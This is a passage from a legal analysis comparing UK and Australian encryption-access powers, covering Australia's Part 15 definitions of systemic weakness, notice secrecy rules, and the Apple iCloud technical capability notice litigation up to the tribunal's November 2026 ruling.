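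Suppose the Toronto company's messages are end-to-end encrypted and police want to read one suspect's. The ban would clearly apply to a notice requiring the company to put a spare decryption key in every copy of its app. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a notice requiring the company to send the suspect's phone an altered update that copied messages before the app encrypted them. A software update on one person's phone counts as target technology, so the weakness falls outside the basic definition. The government could add that the company already sends updates to phones every week and that this one would reach a single device.

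The company could reply that it would have to build a tool that makes its own app expose a user's information, and that anyone who stole the tool could use it on any phone. If the company is right about the risk of theft, the ban applies even though the police want access to only one phone. The outcome depends on how likely theft must be before the risk is "material", which Part 15 does not specify. The wording slightly favours the company because the ban covers any act likely to endanger other people's information, which includes building the tool if theft is likely enough.

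Part 15 also does not define "class" in the phrase "whole class of technology", and a broader class makes the ban weaker. If the class is the Toronto company's app, a weakness in every copy of the app is systemic. If the class is all messaging apps, the government could argue that the same weakness is not systemic because it affects only one member of the class. The clauses on decryption and on systemic methods of encryption prohibit some of the weaknesses this argument would allow, but a weakness that neither clause covers could still be permitted.

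The definition of target technology is also wide, covering any data processing device that a particular person uses, even indirectly. Read literally, it includes a server that a suspect shares with thousands of other customers. A weakness in that server would then fall outside the basic definition of a systemic weakness, and the other customers would have to rely on the clause about material risk for protection.

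Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, joined other civil society organisations in asking the PJCIS to fix the definitions of systemic weakness, systemic vulnerability and target technology. Its first preference was for Parliament to repeal the whole 2018 Act.

On encryption, another rule may protect companies more reliably than the disputed definition. The Attorney-General can use a capability notice to order a company to remove electronic protection that it is already able to remove, but not to acquire that ability. The UK regulations do allow an order to acquire it, so the Toronto company could face a demand from the UK that Australia's Attorney-General has no power to make.

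### Warrants, interception and stored data

A notice can make the company help carry out a warrant that the agency already has, or prepare to help with future ones, but it cannot replace a warrant. For example, if police have a warrant for a suspect's stored messages, they can use an assistance notice to make the company deliver them in a readable format.

Part 15 also stops the police from avoiding Australian warrant laws by having the Toronto company's Canadian staff do the work. In deciding whether an agency would need a warrant, everyone must assume that those laws apply abroad as well as in Australia.

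The Australian and UK notices differ most on interception, because an Australian capability notice cannot require a company to make its telecommunications service capable of interception or of delivering intercepted material to the agencies. It also cannot require the company to keep the kinds of data that Australia's data retention law covers, or a record of its customers' web browsing.

The bar exists because carriers already have standing duties under the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979. Without it, an Attorney-General could secretly extend those public duties to one company at a time. The bar has two gaps. It covers only capability notices, so an agency could still ask a company to voluntarily build an interception capability. It also protects only companies that supply a "telecommunications service" as the 1979 Act uses the term, so it may not protect every messaging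 app.

### Costs, penalties and the courts

By default, a company neither profits from complying with a compulsory notice nor bears the reasonable costs of doing so. A capability notice must name an official to negotiate the costs and other terms with the company. If the two fail to agree, an arbitrator decides. If they can't agree on an arbitrator, the communications regulator appoints one when a carrier is involved. In other cases the Attorney-General does, which is awkward because the Attorney-General also gave the notice.

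This is more generous than the UK rule, under which the government's contribution need only be more than nothing. But the Attorney-General can set the Australian rule aside by declaring that applying it would be contrary to the public interest. The Attorney-General must first consider several matters, including the burden on the company, and must tell the relevant watchdog within seven days of the declaration. The company also has a constitutional protection, because the cost provisions have no effect if they would let the government acquire property on unjust terms.

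A company that ignores a notice risks a civil penalty. For companies other than carriers, the maximum is 47,619 penalty units, the unit Australian law uses to set fines. A unit was worth A$210 in 2018, which made the maximum just under A$10 million, and its value has risen since. Individuals face up to 238 units. Carriers are subject to the Act's general penalty rules. The government can also ask a court for an injunction or accept a binding undertaking from the company. A company has to comply only "to the extent that [it] is capable of doing so", which should protect a company that tries to comply and fails.

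The penalties also apply to conduct outside Australia, but a company that is not a carrier has a defence if complying with the notice in a foreign country would break that country's law. The Toronto company would have to prove the conflict with Canadian law. The defence covers only penalty proceedings, so on its wording it doesn't prevent an injunction.

Part 15 has no appeal against the merits of a notice, and once a notice is in force the company can't send it back for review as it could in the UK. The 2018 Act also took these decisions out of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, the usual statute for challenging federal officials' decisions. The company can still ask the High Court or the Federal Court to correct a legal error. It can also refuse to comply and argue in the penalty proceedings that the notice has no effect, for instance because it requires a systemic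 weakness, but it would risk millions of dollars in penalties.

A company that complies with a notice, or tries to in good faith, is immune from civil claims over what it did, so a customer who lost data because of the work would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

### The reviews of 2020 and 2021

The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), an official who reviews Australia's security laws, reported on the 2018 Act to the Attorney-General on 30 June 2020. In *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*, the Monitor accepted that agencies needed nearly all of the new powers, but found the Act proportionate only if Parliament changed who could authorise the compulsory notices.

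The Monitor wanted to move the power to issue assistance notices from agency heads, and the power over capability notices from the Attorney-General, to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. A new Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a retired judge with access to technical advice, would sit on the tribunal, help it decide on notices and monitor how agencies used the powers. The tribunal could also rule on technical questions such as whether a weakness was systemic, under definitions that the Monitor thought Parliament should amend. The law firm Corrs' *Australia's security monitor recommends changes to controversial anti-encryption legislation* highlights the central idea, that the decision-maker should be technically informed and independent of the agency using the power. Voluntary requests would stay the same, except that they would use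 a standard form.

Almost everyone outside government who made a submission wanted a tribunal member or judicial officer to authorise the notices. Government bodies replied that the existing conditions worked well and that oversight was sufficient. They also argued that a notice only ensures that agencies can read what they obtain under a warrant, and that the safeguard belongs with the warrant because it is what authorises access.

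The Monitor rejected this argument, reasoning that people need stronger safeguards in the virtual world than in the physical one because trust matters more there and the effects of technology are wide and hard to predict. A simpler reply is that whoever issues a warrant considers whether to look at one suspect's communications, not whether the company should have changed its systems in the first place or how the change affects its other customers. If ministers alone decide on the change, a safeguard at the warrant stage comes too late to help.

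The Monitor's plan borrowed the title of a British office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, which an independent report published by the UK government describes as providing both judicial and technical oversight of surveillance powers. The Australian version would have gone further, because the tribunal would have made the decision itself instead of reviewing a minister's.

The PJCIS had a statutory deadline of 30 September 2020 for its own review but did not report until December 2021. Its *Review of the amendments made by the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment* (2021) examined complaints about the definitions, among other matters, and made 29 recommendations. Labor members added a separate comment. The committee's announcement, *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime*, supported keeping the powers with additional safeguards and oversight. This was more comfortable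 for the government than the Monitor's view that the Act would be proportionate only with a new decision-maker.

Parliament has since widened the powers by acting on one of the Monitor's recommendations. The Monitor had found that anti-corruption bodies were hindered by being unable to use the notices. InnovationAus' *Govt backtracks on plan to extend encryption powers to corruption watchdogs* reports that in early 2019 the government introduced a bill to include them, but that it did not pass before that year's election. The version of the Telecommunications Act in force in April 2025 includes the National Anti-Corruption Commission and its state counterparts.

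The same version leaves the rest of the scheme largely as the Monitor found it. Agency heads still issue assistance notices, the Attorney-General still gives capability notices with the Communications Minister's approval, and the definition of a systemic weakness has not changed since December 2018. The government introduced another Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment Bill in 2025, but despite its name it has little to do with these notices. It changes the 1979 interception Act, the Surveillance Devices Act 2004 and the Crimes Act 1914, according to PJCIS (2025), which recommended in October that Parliament pass the bill unamended.

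The authorisation rules appear to be unchanged as of October 2026. Any government that wanted to revive the Monitor's plan would need to adapt it, because the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in 2024.

### The UK and Australian procedures compared

| | UK notice | Australian notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | A Secretary of State | The Attorney-General, at the request of ASIO or an interception agency |
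| Who must approve it | A Judicial Commissioner | The Communications Minister |
| Consultation | Required | Required, normally for at least 28 days |
| Outside assessment | After the notice, by the Technical Advisory Board and a Judicial Commissioner, within 180 days | Before the notice, by a technical expert and a former judge, with no fixed deadline |
| Effect of the assessment | The minister can reject it but needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to confirm or vary the notice | The Attorney-General must consider it but can reject it |
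| Ability to remove encryption | The company may have to keep or build it, where reasonably practicable | The company cannot be made to build it |
| Interception capability | Yes | Not for a telecommunications service |
| Duration | Two years, renewable with a Judicial Commissioner's approval | 180 days by default and 12 months at most, but the Attorney-General can extend it with the company's agreement or replace it without |
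| Costs | The government must contribute something | The government pays reasonable costs, unless the Attorney-General declares otherwise |
| Enforcement | Injunction | Civil penalty, injunction or binding undertaking |
| Defence if compliance would break foreign law | None in the notice sections | Yes, in penalty proceedings against companies other than carriers |

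## Who may know that a notice exists?

Companies in both countries must keep a notice secret, but the two laws differ on who else may learn of it. A company that receives a UK notice needs a minister's permission to tell anyone, and the government's policy is not to say whether any particular notice exists. Under Australian law, disclosing a notice is punishable by up to five years in prison, but there are exceptions, and companies may publish how many notices they have received. Newspapers reported in February 2025 that Apple had received a UK notice, and the Home Office refused to confirm it until a tribunal ruled against that refusal in November 2026.

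### The British ban on disclosure

Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* prohibits a company from disclosing the existence or contents of a notice without the Secretary of State's permission. The ban also applies personally to the company's employees and anyone else it engages for its business. An engineer or contractor who worked on the Toronto company's new capability would also need permission to disclose the notice.

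The section contains no exceptions, even for lawyers or regulators. A court would be unlikely to read it as stopping a company from instructing lawyers to challenge a notice, but the company would have to rely on the minister's permission or general legal principles. The section also sets no end date, so, read literally, it would require the Toronto company to get permission before mentioning a notice that the minister had revoked years earlier.

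Section 255's ban on disclosure doesn't clearly cover the consultation that the minister must hold with a company before giving it a notice, because the ban binds a person "to whom a relevant notice is given". A company that objected strongly enough could try to publicise the proposal during the consultation, but the government might have other legal means of stopping it.

The main sanction for a breach is an injunction, as it is for failing to comply with the notice. An injunction works well against a company that is known to be planning an announcement, but it is much less useful once the announcement has been widely reported, because a court cannot make the information secret again.

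The ban is even weaker abroad, because the limits on enforcing a notice against a foreign company also apply to the ban. If the Toronto company received a notice about equipment interference and announced it from Canada, the company would break the Act, but the minister could not take it to a UK court over the announcement. The minister could still seek an injunction against the company's staff in London.

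### The Australian offence and its exceptions

Australia makes disclosure a crime under Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997, with a maximum sentence of five years' imprisonment. The offence applies to companies, their employees and their contractors, and to the police officers, officials and outside assessors who deal with notices. It covers voluntary requests, the two compulsory notices and the consultation before a capability notice. It is unclear whether the British section covers that consultation.

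The definition of protected information includes the "non-existence" of a notice. On that wording, a company could commit an offence by telling its customers that it had never received one. This would prevent companies from using "warrant canaries", which are regular statements that a company has received no secret orders. The company stops making the statements when it receives one.

Part 15 does allow people to disclose information about a request or notice:

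- to get legal advice about Part 15
- for legal proceedings connected with Part 15
- to officials of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security or the Commonwealth Ombudsman, for their oversight work
- where another Australian law requires it
- to carry out Part 15 itself, for example by arranging the work
- with written authorisation

A company can ask for authorisation to disclose particular details. The Attorney-General rules on details of a capability notice, and the head of an agency rules on details of that agency's own request or assistance notice. This resembles the British system of ministerial permission, but an Australian company needs permission less often because it can already go to a lawyer or a watchdog.

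Without asking permission, a company can also disclose how many requests, assistance notices and capability notices it received during a period of at least six months, as long as it doesn't break the figures down by agency or in any other way. The Toronto company could report that it had received one Australian capability notice in the first half of 2027. Its customers would not learn what the notice required, but they would know to ask about the company's next redesign. Reporting a UK notice in the same way would disclose its existence, so the company would need the minister's permission.

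The Australian government must also publish a minister's annual report on how many requests and notices the police and other interception agencies have used, and which kinds of serious offence they related to. ASIO, the security service, has to count its requests and notices for its own annual report, but the government can leave those figures out of the public version. The public totals may therefore not cover national security cases.

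An employee of the Toronto company who leaked an Australian notice would risk prison, while one who leaked a UK notice would face no criminal charge under section 255. But only the Australian rules give outsiders a regular, lawful way to find out that the government has issued notices.

### Neither confirm nor deny

The ban in section 255 on disclosing a notice applies to companies. The British government stays silent under a policy called "neither confirm nor deny", which means it refuses to say whether a secret measure exists.

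The policy makes sense only if the government applies it consistently. Suppose journalists ask the Home Office about ten messaging companies, one of which has a notice. If officials truthfully deny that the other nine have notices, their refusal to comment on the tenth reveals that it has one. They therefore have to refuse to comment on all ten, even though denying the other nine would do no direct harm. For the same reason, the policy is much less effective if officials give a reporter the real answer in private.

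The Home Office also used the policy to refuse a request for information about the notice it had reportedly given to Apple. It cited the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000 for security bodies, national security, law enforcement and commercial interests. After a complaint, the Information Commissioner, who regulates the Act, decided on 5 February 2026 that the Home Office was entitled to refuse under section 23(5), the exemption for security bodies (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

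That exemption applies when confirming or denying would itself disclose information that came from, or relates to, bodies such as MI5 and GCHQ. A public authority doesn't have to show that the answer would cause any harm, and the Commissioner doesn't weigh the public interest in having it. The decision is therefore little evidence of whether secrecy was needed. Nine months later, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal had to consider whether confirming the notice would damage national security, and its ruling was much less favourable to the Home Office.

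### The 2025 ruling on the bare details of the case

When Apple first took its dispute to the tribunal, in early 2025, the Home Secretary wanted to keep the case itself secret. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the tribunal's first open ruling on the matter, Singh and Johnson (2025) wrote that she had asked for an order barring anyone from disclosing the fact of the claim, its details or the names of the parties, which they called "the bare details of the case". The tribunal granted the order temporarily, because otherwise she would have lost the secrecy before she could argue for it.

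She then asked the tribunal not to list the hearing publicly. The judges refused, calling it "a truly extraordinary step" to hold a hearing without revealing even that it was taking place. They did not rule out such a step in an exceptionally rare case, but the evidence had not shown that a listing without names would create any real risk. On 10 March 2025 the tribunal announced on its website a hearing for 14 March, giving the case number and the judges' names but not the parties' names.

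In response to the announcement, the BBC and nine other media organisations, the news agency PA Media and three campaign groups submitted written arguments for openness, and five members of the US Congress sent a letter. None of them could attend the hearing. The judges reasoned that admitting campaigners would reveal the parties and the subject of the case, which the Home Secretary was asking them to keep secret. Instead they asked counsel to the tribunal, a barrister who assists the judges, to argue from the outsiders' point of view.

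The legal test also favoured the Home Secretary. Rule 7 of the tribunal's rules requires it to prevent disclosures that would be contrary to the public interest or prejudicial to national security. Singh and Johnson held that they had to accept the Home Secretary's conclusion about the danger unless it was irrational or involved some other legal error, such as a serious flaw in its logic or method.

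On 7 April 2025 the judges nevertheless rejected the Home Secretary's application and named the parties. They gave their reasons in a longer judgment, which only Apple and the Home Office received, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Given the test the judges had set themselves, they must have found something seriously wrong with the Home Secretary's reasoning, but the public cannot see what.

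This ruling revealed only that a case about the power to give notices existed. Singh and Johnson warned readers not to take it as a sign that the press reports were accurate. So for another nineteen months the public knew that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over technical capability notices, but neither side would say whether Apple had received one.

### Arguing about a notice that nobody would confirm

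The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, along with two individuals, brought their own claim. They had to challenge a notice without knowing what it required, and the tribunal refused to make the government disclose the terms of any revised version, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The tribunal planned to hear the case on "assumed facts" instead.

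When judges rule on assumed facts, they decide what the law would be if those facts were true, without anyone having to admit that they are. This works for a question such as whether the Act permits a particular kind of notice at all, but poorly for proportionality, which depends on what the notice demands, how many people it affects and what the government hopes to gain. The ruling could also be of little use if the real notice turned out to be narrower or wider than the assumed one.

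### The 2026 ruling on the existence of the notice

The tribunal returned to the question after Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. The Home Secretary still argued that making her confirm or deny that she had given Apple a notice would damage national security. Apple and the campaigners replied that the notice was already public knowledge.

The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), heard the argument on 17 September in three parts. Everyone could attend the open part, but the tribunal excluded the campaigners from the private part and both the campaigners and Apple from the closed part. The tribunal's own counsel made arguments on behalf of whoever was excluded. On 19 November the judges issued an open judgment, along with a private and a closed one containing details that rule 7 prevents them from publishing.

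The open judgment lists what government sources had apparently told newspapers. In early 2025, *The Times* reported that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the order to Apple. That July, the *Financial Times* quoted an official in the UK's technology department as saying that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 1 October 2025, the same newspaper reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The article included the Home Office's formal refusal to confirm or deny any notice, and remarks by "two senior British government figures" that the US administration had stopped pressing the UK to rescind the order.

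*Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026), a legal case note, records the Home Secretary's evidence that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" the existence of a notice. She also said an investigation had found no government source for the newspaper reports, but gave the tribunal no details of it. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges did not accept this evidence and found that press briefings had taken place and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers (ministers' political aides) had authorised them.

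The judges reached that finding by inference, without a confession or a named source. The sources might have been officials who disliked the policy and leaked against their ministers' wishes. But the reports came from two newspapers over several months, and some of the remarks read like a government explaining its position. Only the Home Secretary could have provided a proper account of the leak investigation, which might have supported the view that the leaks were unauthorised.

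According to a letter to the tribunal from two members of the US Congress, the UK government had also permitted Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff. Stanciuc reports that the judges treated this as another clear departure from the policy. Their reasoning makes it harder for ministers to use their power to permit disclosure, because each permission becomes evidence that they did not really need secrecy.

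The Home Secretary's evidence of damage was also thin. She relied on a statement from the 2025 hearing in which Lucy Montgomery-Pott, a senior Home Office official, explained the harm she expected if the public learned of the fact, substance or parties of the case. The tribunal then published the parties' names and the subject, so by September 2026 the Home Office had had seventeen months to see whether any of that harm had happened. As the Administrative Court Blog notes, the Home Secretary produced no assessment showing that it had. She was therefore asking the judges to trust a prediction without checking it against the closest available test, the effects of that disclosure. The disclosure may still have been harmful, since some damage to intelligence work is slow to appear.

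The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice, and that people could find the answer by asking Google's chatbot. The government's best reply would be that official confirmation removes doubts that newspaper reports leave. This is often a good argument, and the main reason for refusing to comment on rumours. It is much weaker when the rumours come from the government's own authorised briefings, because readers then have good reason to believe them.

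According to 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (2026), the tribunal held that the Home Secretary had failed to show that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security, so the parties may now say publicly that Apple has one. 11KBW is a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case.

The tribunal decided the case on whether disclosure would damage national security. This mattered because the tribunal had described rule 7 in earlier cases as an absolute prohibition, so judges cannot allow a disclosure that would cause such damage, however strong the argument for open justice. The claimants could therefore win only if the claim of damage failed.

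The tribunal's rulings differ on how much judges should defer to ministers on this question. The 2025 ruling required judges to accept the Home Secretary's conclusion unless it was irrational or legally flawed. Another case that year said the tribunal should make its own assessment, giving great weight to the government's view. According to the Administrative Court Blog, the 2026 judges still respected the Home Secretary's view, but only as far as they could have confidence in it. Ministers now have good reason to give the court an up-to-date assessment.

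### What stays secret

The ruling covers only the existence of the notice. The judges agreed that publishing the whole notice would damage national security, but Stanciuc reports that they did not accept that every detail had to stay secret. They will decide later which details the public can see. Until then, Apple needs the Home Secretary's permission to describe what the notice requires.

The ruling will make the main hearing, which the parties expect in the first half of 2027, much more open. Two of Apple's five grounds of challenge concern the limits of the power, so the tribunal can hear them entirely in public. Other parts of the case may still require private or closed sessions.

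The 2026 ruling will probably do little for other companies. Apple's case involved authorised briefings, public statements by senior American officials and years of press coverage. If the Toronto company received a notice and nobody leaked it, the Home Secretary could fairly say that confirming it would tell the public something new, and the judges would have no departure from her policy to hold against her. The 2025 ruling might help the company more, because it suggests that the tribunal will at least list a hearing and may name the parties, but the judges based that decision on the evidence in one case and left room for exceptions.

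### Weighing the secrecy

The strongest argument for secrecy is that suspects would otherwise change services. If the public knew that the Toronto company had to be able to unlock messages, a careful drug trafficker would move to a rival app that had no notice, and the government would have paid for a capability that caught only careless people. This problem is worse for targeted orders than for industry-wide duties. CALEA publicly requires every American telephone carrier to be able to carry out wiretaps, so switching carriers doesn't help a suspect avoid them.

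Secrecy about a notice's existence is easier to defend for small, specialised services than for companies the size of Apple. Criminals might abandon a small app overnight if they learned of a notice, whereas many people would keep using a service with hundreds of millions of users out of habit or because their friends use it. The largest services also have the most innocent customers with an interest in knowing.

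Secrecy can also protect the company. Once people know it has a notice, customers and shareholders can press it to resist, foreign governments can press it to build the same capability for them, and hackers learn where to look for a weakness. But companies don't always want this protection, and Apple went to court to escape it. Letting the company choose whether to disclose a notice would serve its interests better than a ban on disclosure, although it would not solve the government's problem with suspects.

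Customers cannot judge a service if they don't know that its security has changed. Apple withdrew an encryption feature in the UK in February 2025. The Record, a cyber-security news site, reported that Apple would have broken the law by telling customers that a notice was the reason. Customers could see that the feature had gone but had to rely on newspapers for an explanation. If a company complied with a notice without withdrawing anything, customers might see no change.

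Legislatures have the same difficulty. In 2025 members of Congress asked the tribunal for permission to discuss the reported notice, and the judges replied that they had no power to grant it. By 2026 the UK had let Apple brief parts of the US executive but had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the issue in further detail with Congress. In effect, a British minister was deciding which branch of the American government could hear from an American company about a risk to American customers. Section 255 also has no exception for telling British MPs.

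Foreign regulators may get misleading answers. If Canada's privacy regulator asked the Toronto company whether it could read its users' messages, an honest reply might reveal a UK notice. The company would have to get the minister's permission, refuse to answer or break one country's law. Australia's exceptions might not help, because the exception for legally required disclosures covers only those required by Australian law.

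A notice to one company also affects its rivals, because it shows what the government might demand from them. Will Cathcart, who runs the messaging service WhatsApp, gave the tribunal evidence that the Apple notice would set a "dangerous precedent". The judges refused to let WhatsApp intervene in the campaigners' case, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. Under an industry-wide duty, WhatsApp could have read the rule and argued about its wording, but because the notice was secret, it had to rely on newspaper reports of what the notice required.

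Secrecy causes problems even for the government. While it refused to discuss the notice to Apple, officials could not publicly explain what limits the notice contained or correct any errors in the reports about it. When critics described the notice as a blanket power over everyone's files, ministers could reply only with general statements about warrants.

Despite these drawbacks, some secrecy is justified. Publishing the technical details of a capability would help attackers and suspects, and would add little to public debate about whether the government should have the power. The case for hiding a notice's existence is much weaker, at least for a large service. Australia already lets companies publish totals that can reveal that a capability notice exists, and the UK could copy that rule without disclosing what any notice requires. It could keep an exception for small services whose users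 would be likely to leave.

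## What has happened when the powers were used?

Apple is the only company publicly known to have received a UK notice. It withdrew a security feature from its British customers and sued the Home Secretary, and American objections seem to have persuaded the Home Office to narrow its demand. No court has yet decided whether the original or the narrowed demand was lawful. In Australia, police and crime agencies made 18 voluntary requests in the first two reporting years and issued no compulsory notices.

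The November 2026 ruling confirmed only that Apple has a notice. All other details come from newspapers, American officials, Apple's own statements and a tribunal document based on assumed facts.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Home Office orders Apple to provide access to iCloud data worldwide | Newspaper reports and assumed facts |
| 21 February 2025 | Apple withdraws Advanced Data Protection from the UK | Apple's own statement |
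| Early 2025 | Apple brings its first claim | Tribunal judgment |
| August 2025 | The UK agrees to drop its demand for Americans' data | Statement by the US Director of National Intelligence |
| September 2025 | The Home Office issues a new order limited to British users | Newspaper reports |
| October 2025 | The tribunal dismisses Apple's first claim | Tribunal judgment, with the month from Liberty |
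| July 2026 | Apple brings its second claim | Tribunal judgment |
| 19 November 2026 | The tribunal rules that the parties can say Apple has a notice | Tribunal judgment |
| First half of 2027 | Full hearing | The parties' expectation |

### The January 2025 notice

In its April 2025 ruling, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal recorded the *Washington Post*'s claim that the Home Secretary had served the notice in January. The notice concerned iCloud, which stores customers' photos, notes and device backups on Apple's servers. Apple normally holds the keys to most of this data, so it can give the police a readable copy when they have a warrant.

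Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that Apple introduced in 2022. According to Engadget's *British human rights groups challenge the UK's Apple backdoor order*, it applies end-to-end encryption to device backups, message content, notes and photos, so that even Apple cannot read them.

Backups are valuable to the police because they may contain copies of encrypted messages. Apple's iMessage service encrypts messages between sender and recipient, but if Apple can unlock a phone's backup, police with a warrant for the backup can also get any messages copied there.

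Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes a tribunal document of 27 August 2025 that gives the fullest account of the January notice. On the assumed facts, Apple had to maintain a capability to disclose data from its cloud backup service and to remove electronic protection where practicable. The obligations would "apply globally in respect of the relevant data categories of all iCloud users". They covered data that Apple could already unlock as well as data under Advanced Data Protection.

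The judges did not find that the notice contained these terms. But the assumed facts are better evidence than most of the newspaper reports, because the tribunal had told the government to agree them with Apple, and both knew what the notice required. Bernard Keenan, a surveillance law specialist at University College London, told Computer Weekly that the assumed facts made it "pretty easy to infer the terms of the order".

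The notice did not provide for bulk surveillance of iCloud, although Engadget described the order as giving the government "blanket access" to data under Advanced Data Protection. On the assumed facts, agencies would still need a warrant for a particular person, organisation or set of premises, or a "thematic" warrant covering several targets in one investigation.

Computer Weekly expected the government to argue that it was only preserving powers it had before Apple introduced stronger encryption. This is largely true of backups, because Apple could unlock most of them before 2022. But the argument holds only if a company that could once read its customers' files must remain able to, and the two sides disagree about that.

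### Apple withdraws the feature

Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from the UK two weeks after the *Washington Post*'s article. The company said it was "gravely disappointed" for its British customers and repeated that it had never built a backdoor or master key. The 2024 Act's freeze on changes during a review would not have prevented the withdrawal, because removing encryption makes a company better able to help with warrants.

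By withdrawing Advanced Data Protection in the UK, Apple gave the Home Office some of what it reportedly wanted without building a new tool, which could have been used to decrypt protected accounts elsewhere. British customers who would have used the feature had to rely on encryption that Apple could unlock, so they lost protection against the police and against anyone who might break into Apple's systems.

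The withdrawal may not have been enough to comply. UnHerd's *UK Government hushes up its Apple data grab*, an opinion piece by a campaigner at Big Brother Watch, cites *Financial Times* reporting that the government considered the move insufficient. That fits the assumed facts, since withdrawing only in Britain would leave Apple unable to unlock protected accounts elsewhere.

The feature was still unavailable in the UK after the November 2026 ruling, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. Apple's iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted there. The notice's known effect on British customers is therefore limited to iCloud, but it has outlasted the diplomatic row that followed.

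### The American objections

Within a week of the first report, the US administration faced calls to end intelligence sharing with the UK. On 26 February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said that British access to Americans' encrypted data would be a "clear and egregious violation". In June, American politicians called on Congress to rewrite the Cloud Act, the US law that allows agreements that let foreign police seek data directly from American companies.

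The CLOUD Act gave the US something to bargain with. If Congress restricted the UK's agreement under it, British police could find it harder to get data from American companies, even in ordinary cases unrelated to encryption. The Home Office might then lose more from the dispute than it could gain from the notice.

On 19 August 2025 Gabbard wrote on X that the UK had agreed to drop its "mandate" for a backdoor that would have enabled access to Americans' protected data. She said she had been working on the matter with British officials for months, so she was in a position to know, but she also had an interest in announcing a success. She did not say in the post whether the UK had withdrawn the notice, promised to narrow it, or agreed not to use it against Americans.

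Eight days later, the tribunal's document still described obligations that applied worldwide. Computer Weekly took this as a sign that the UK had not yet dropped its demand. But the government and Apple may have drafted the assumed facts before the diplomatic agreement, since the tribunal had ordered the statement of those facts in July. The document is therefore weak evidence of what the Home Office was still demanding at the end of August.

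If the reports are right, diplomacy narrowed the notice after it had passed the legal safeguards. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* reports that Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, approved the notice to Apple, although the article does not make clear which version. Either way, a judge must have accepted the January notice as lawful, and a foreign government's views would have mattered only if they affected its necessity or proportionality.

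Few other companies could expect the same help. If the Toronto messaging company received a notice that applied worldwide, the Canadian government might object on its behalf but would probably have less influence in London than the US has.

### The September 2025 notice

According to the *Financial Times*, the Home Office's September 2025 order to Apple covers only British users. The date is the best available but unconfirmed. The 2026 judgment by Carmichael and colleagues quotes the newspaper's line about an order "issued in September" in its account of press coverage, but does not adopt the date as a finding.

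The two notices are also easy to confuse in accounts of the ruling. TechRadar identifies the notice that the tribunal confirmed as the one that led Apple to withdraw Advanced Data Protection, but the tribunal concluded only that the Home Secretary "has given Apple a technical capability notice", as quoted in The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Apple's current claim more likely concerns the September notice, because the tribunal dismissed the previous claim a month after that notice, citing "a change of circumstances".

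The press described a new order, but the government has not said whether the Home Office issued a new notice or narrowed the January one. A variation that only removes requirements needs no judge's approval, while a new notice does and also starts a new two-year period.

Reports also differ on who the new order covers. Computer Weekly refers to both "British users" and "British citizens", and points out that Apple may be unable to tell a British citizen in the US from an American living in the UK. Citizenship would be an odd test, because the British rules on notices generally count people who are in the UK, whatever their nationality. Journalists may be using "citizens" as shorthand for people in the UK. If so, the order could cover an American student in London but might not cover a British student in Boston.

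Caroline Wilson Palow, legal director of Privacy International, accepted that limiting the new order to British users looked like progress but told Computer Weekly that the order "may be just as big a threat to worldwide security and privacy". Whether she is right depends on how Apple complies. If Apple has to build a tool that can unlock accounts under Advanced Data Protection, anyone who stole it could use it on accounts anywhere. If Apple can comply by continuing to withhold the feature from British customers, there is no tool to steal, and the direct harm is largely confined to the UK.

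On the second reading, the order would change little about what Apple can do now and would mainly prevent it from offering the encryption feature again. That might explain why Apple still wants to challenge the order after withdrawing the feature. This is an inference, because the order's terms remain secret.

### Two claims and no ruling on the power

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim without a full hearing. In July 2025 it had planned to hear both Apple's case and the campaigners' over seven days in early 2026, according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*. The campaigners' case continued after the dismissal, and the tribunal listed it for December 2026.

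Apple returned to the tribunal in July 2026. Liberty (2026) announced on 4 August that the tribunal had notified it of the new complaint, which again challenged the Home Secretary's powers to give a notice. By the September hearing, all parties agreed that a December trial was impractical and expected to agree a timetable for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

The tribunal dismissed the first claim, so it has never ruled on whether the January notice was lawful. A minister who replaces a disputed notice can make a company start its challenge again. There is no public evidence that the Home Office replaced the notice for this reason, and American pressure is a simpler explanation. Apple will have waited more than two years from the reported January notice for a full hearing.

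The delay also takes up much of a notice's term. If the Home Office gave Apple a new notice in September 2025, the notice would lapse in September 2027 unless the minister renewed it. A hearing in spring 2027, followed by several months of deliberation, could produce a judgment just as the minister was deciding whether to renew it.

It is not known whether Apple referred either notice back to the minister for review. Engadget reports that Apple could not use its appeal to delay compliance. That may be true of a complaint to the tribunal, but the Act suspends any part of a notice that the company refers for review. If Apple had referred the September notice promptly, the 180-day limit would have run out in the spring of 2026, a few months before the second claim. The timing is consistent with a review that went against Apple, but Apple may simply have spent the time preparing its case.

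### Apple's grounds of challenge

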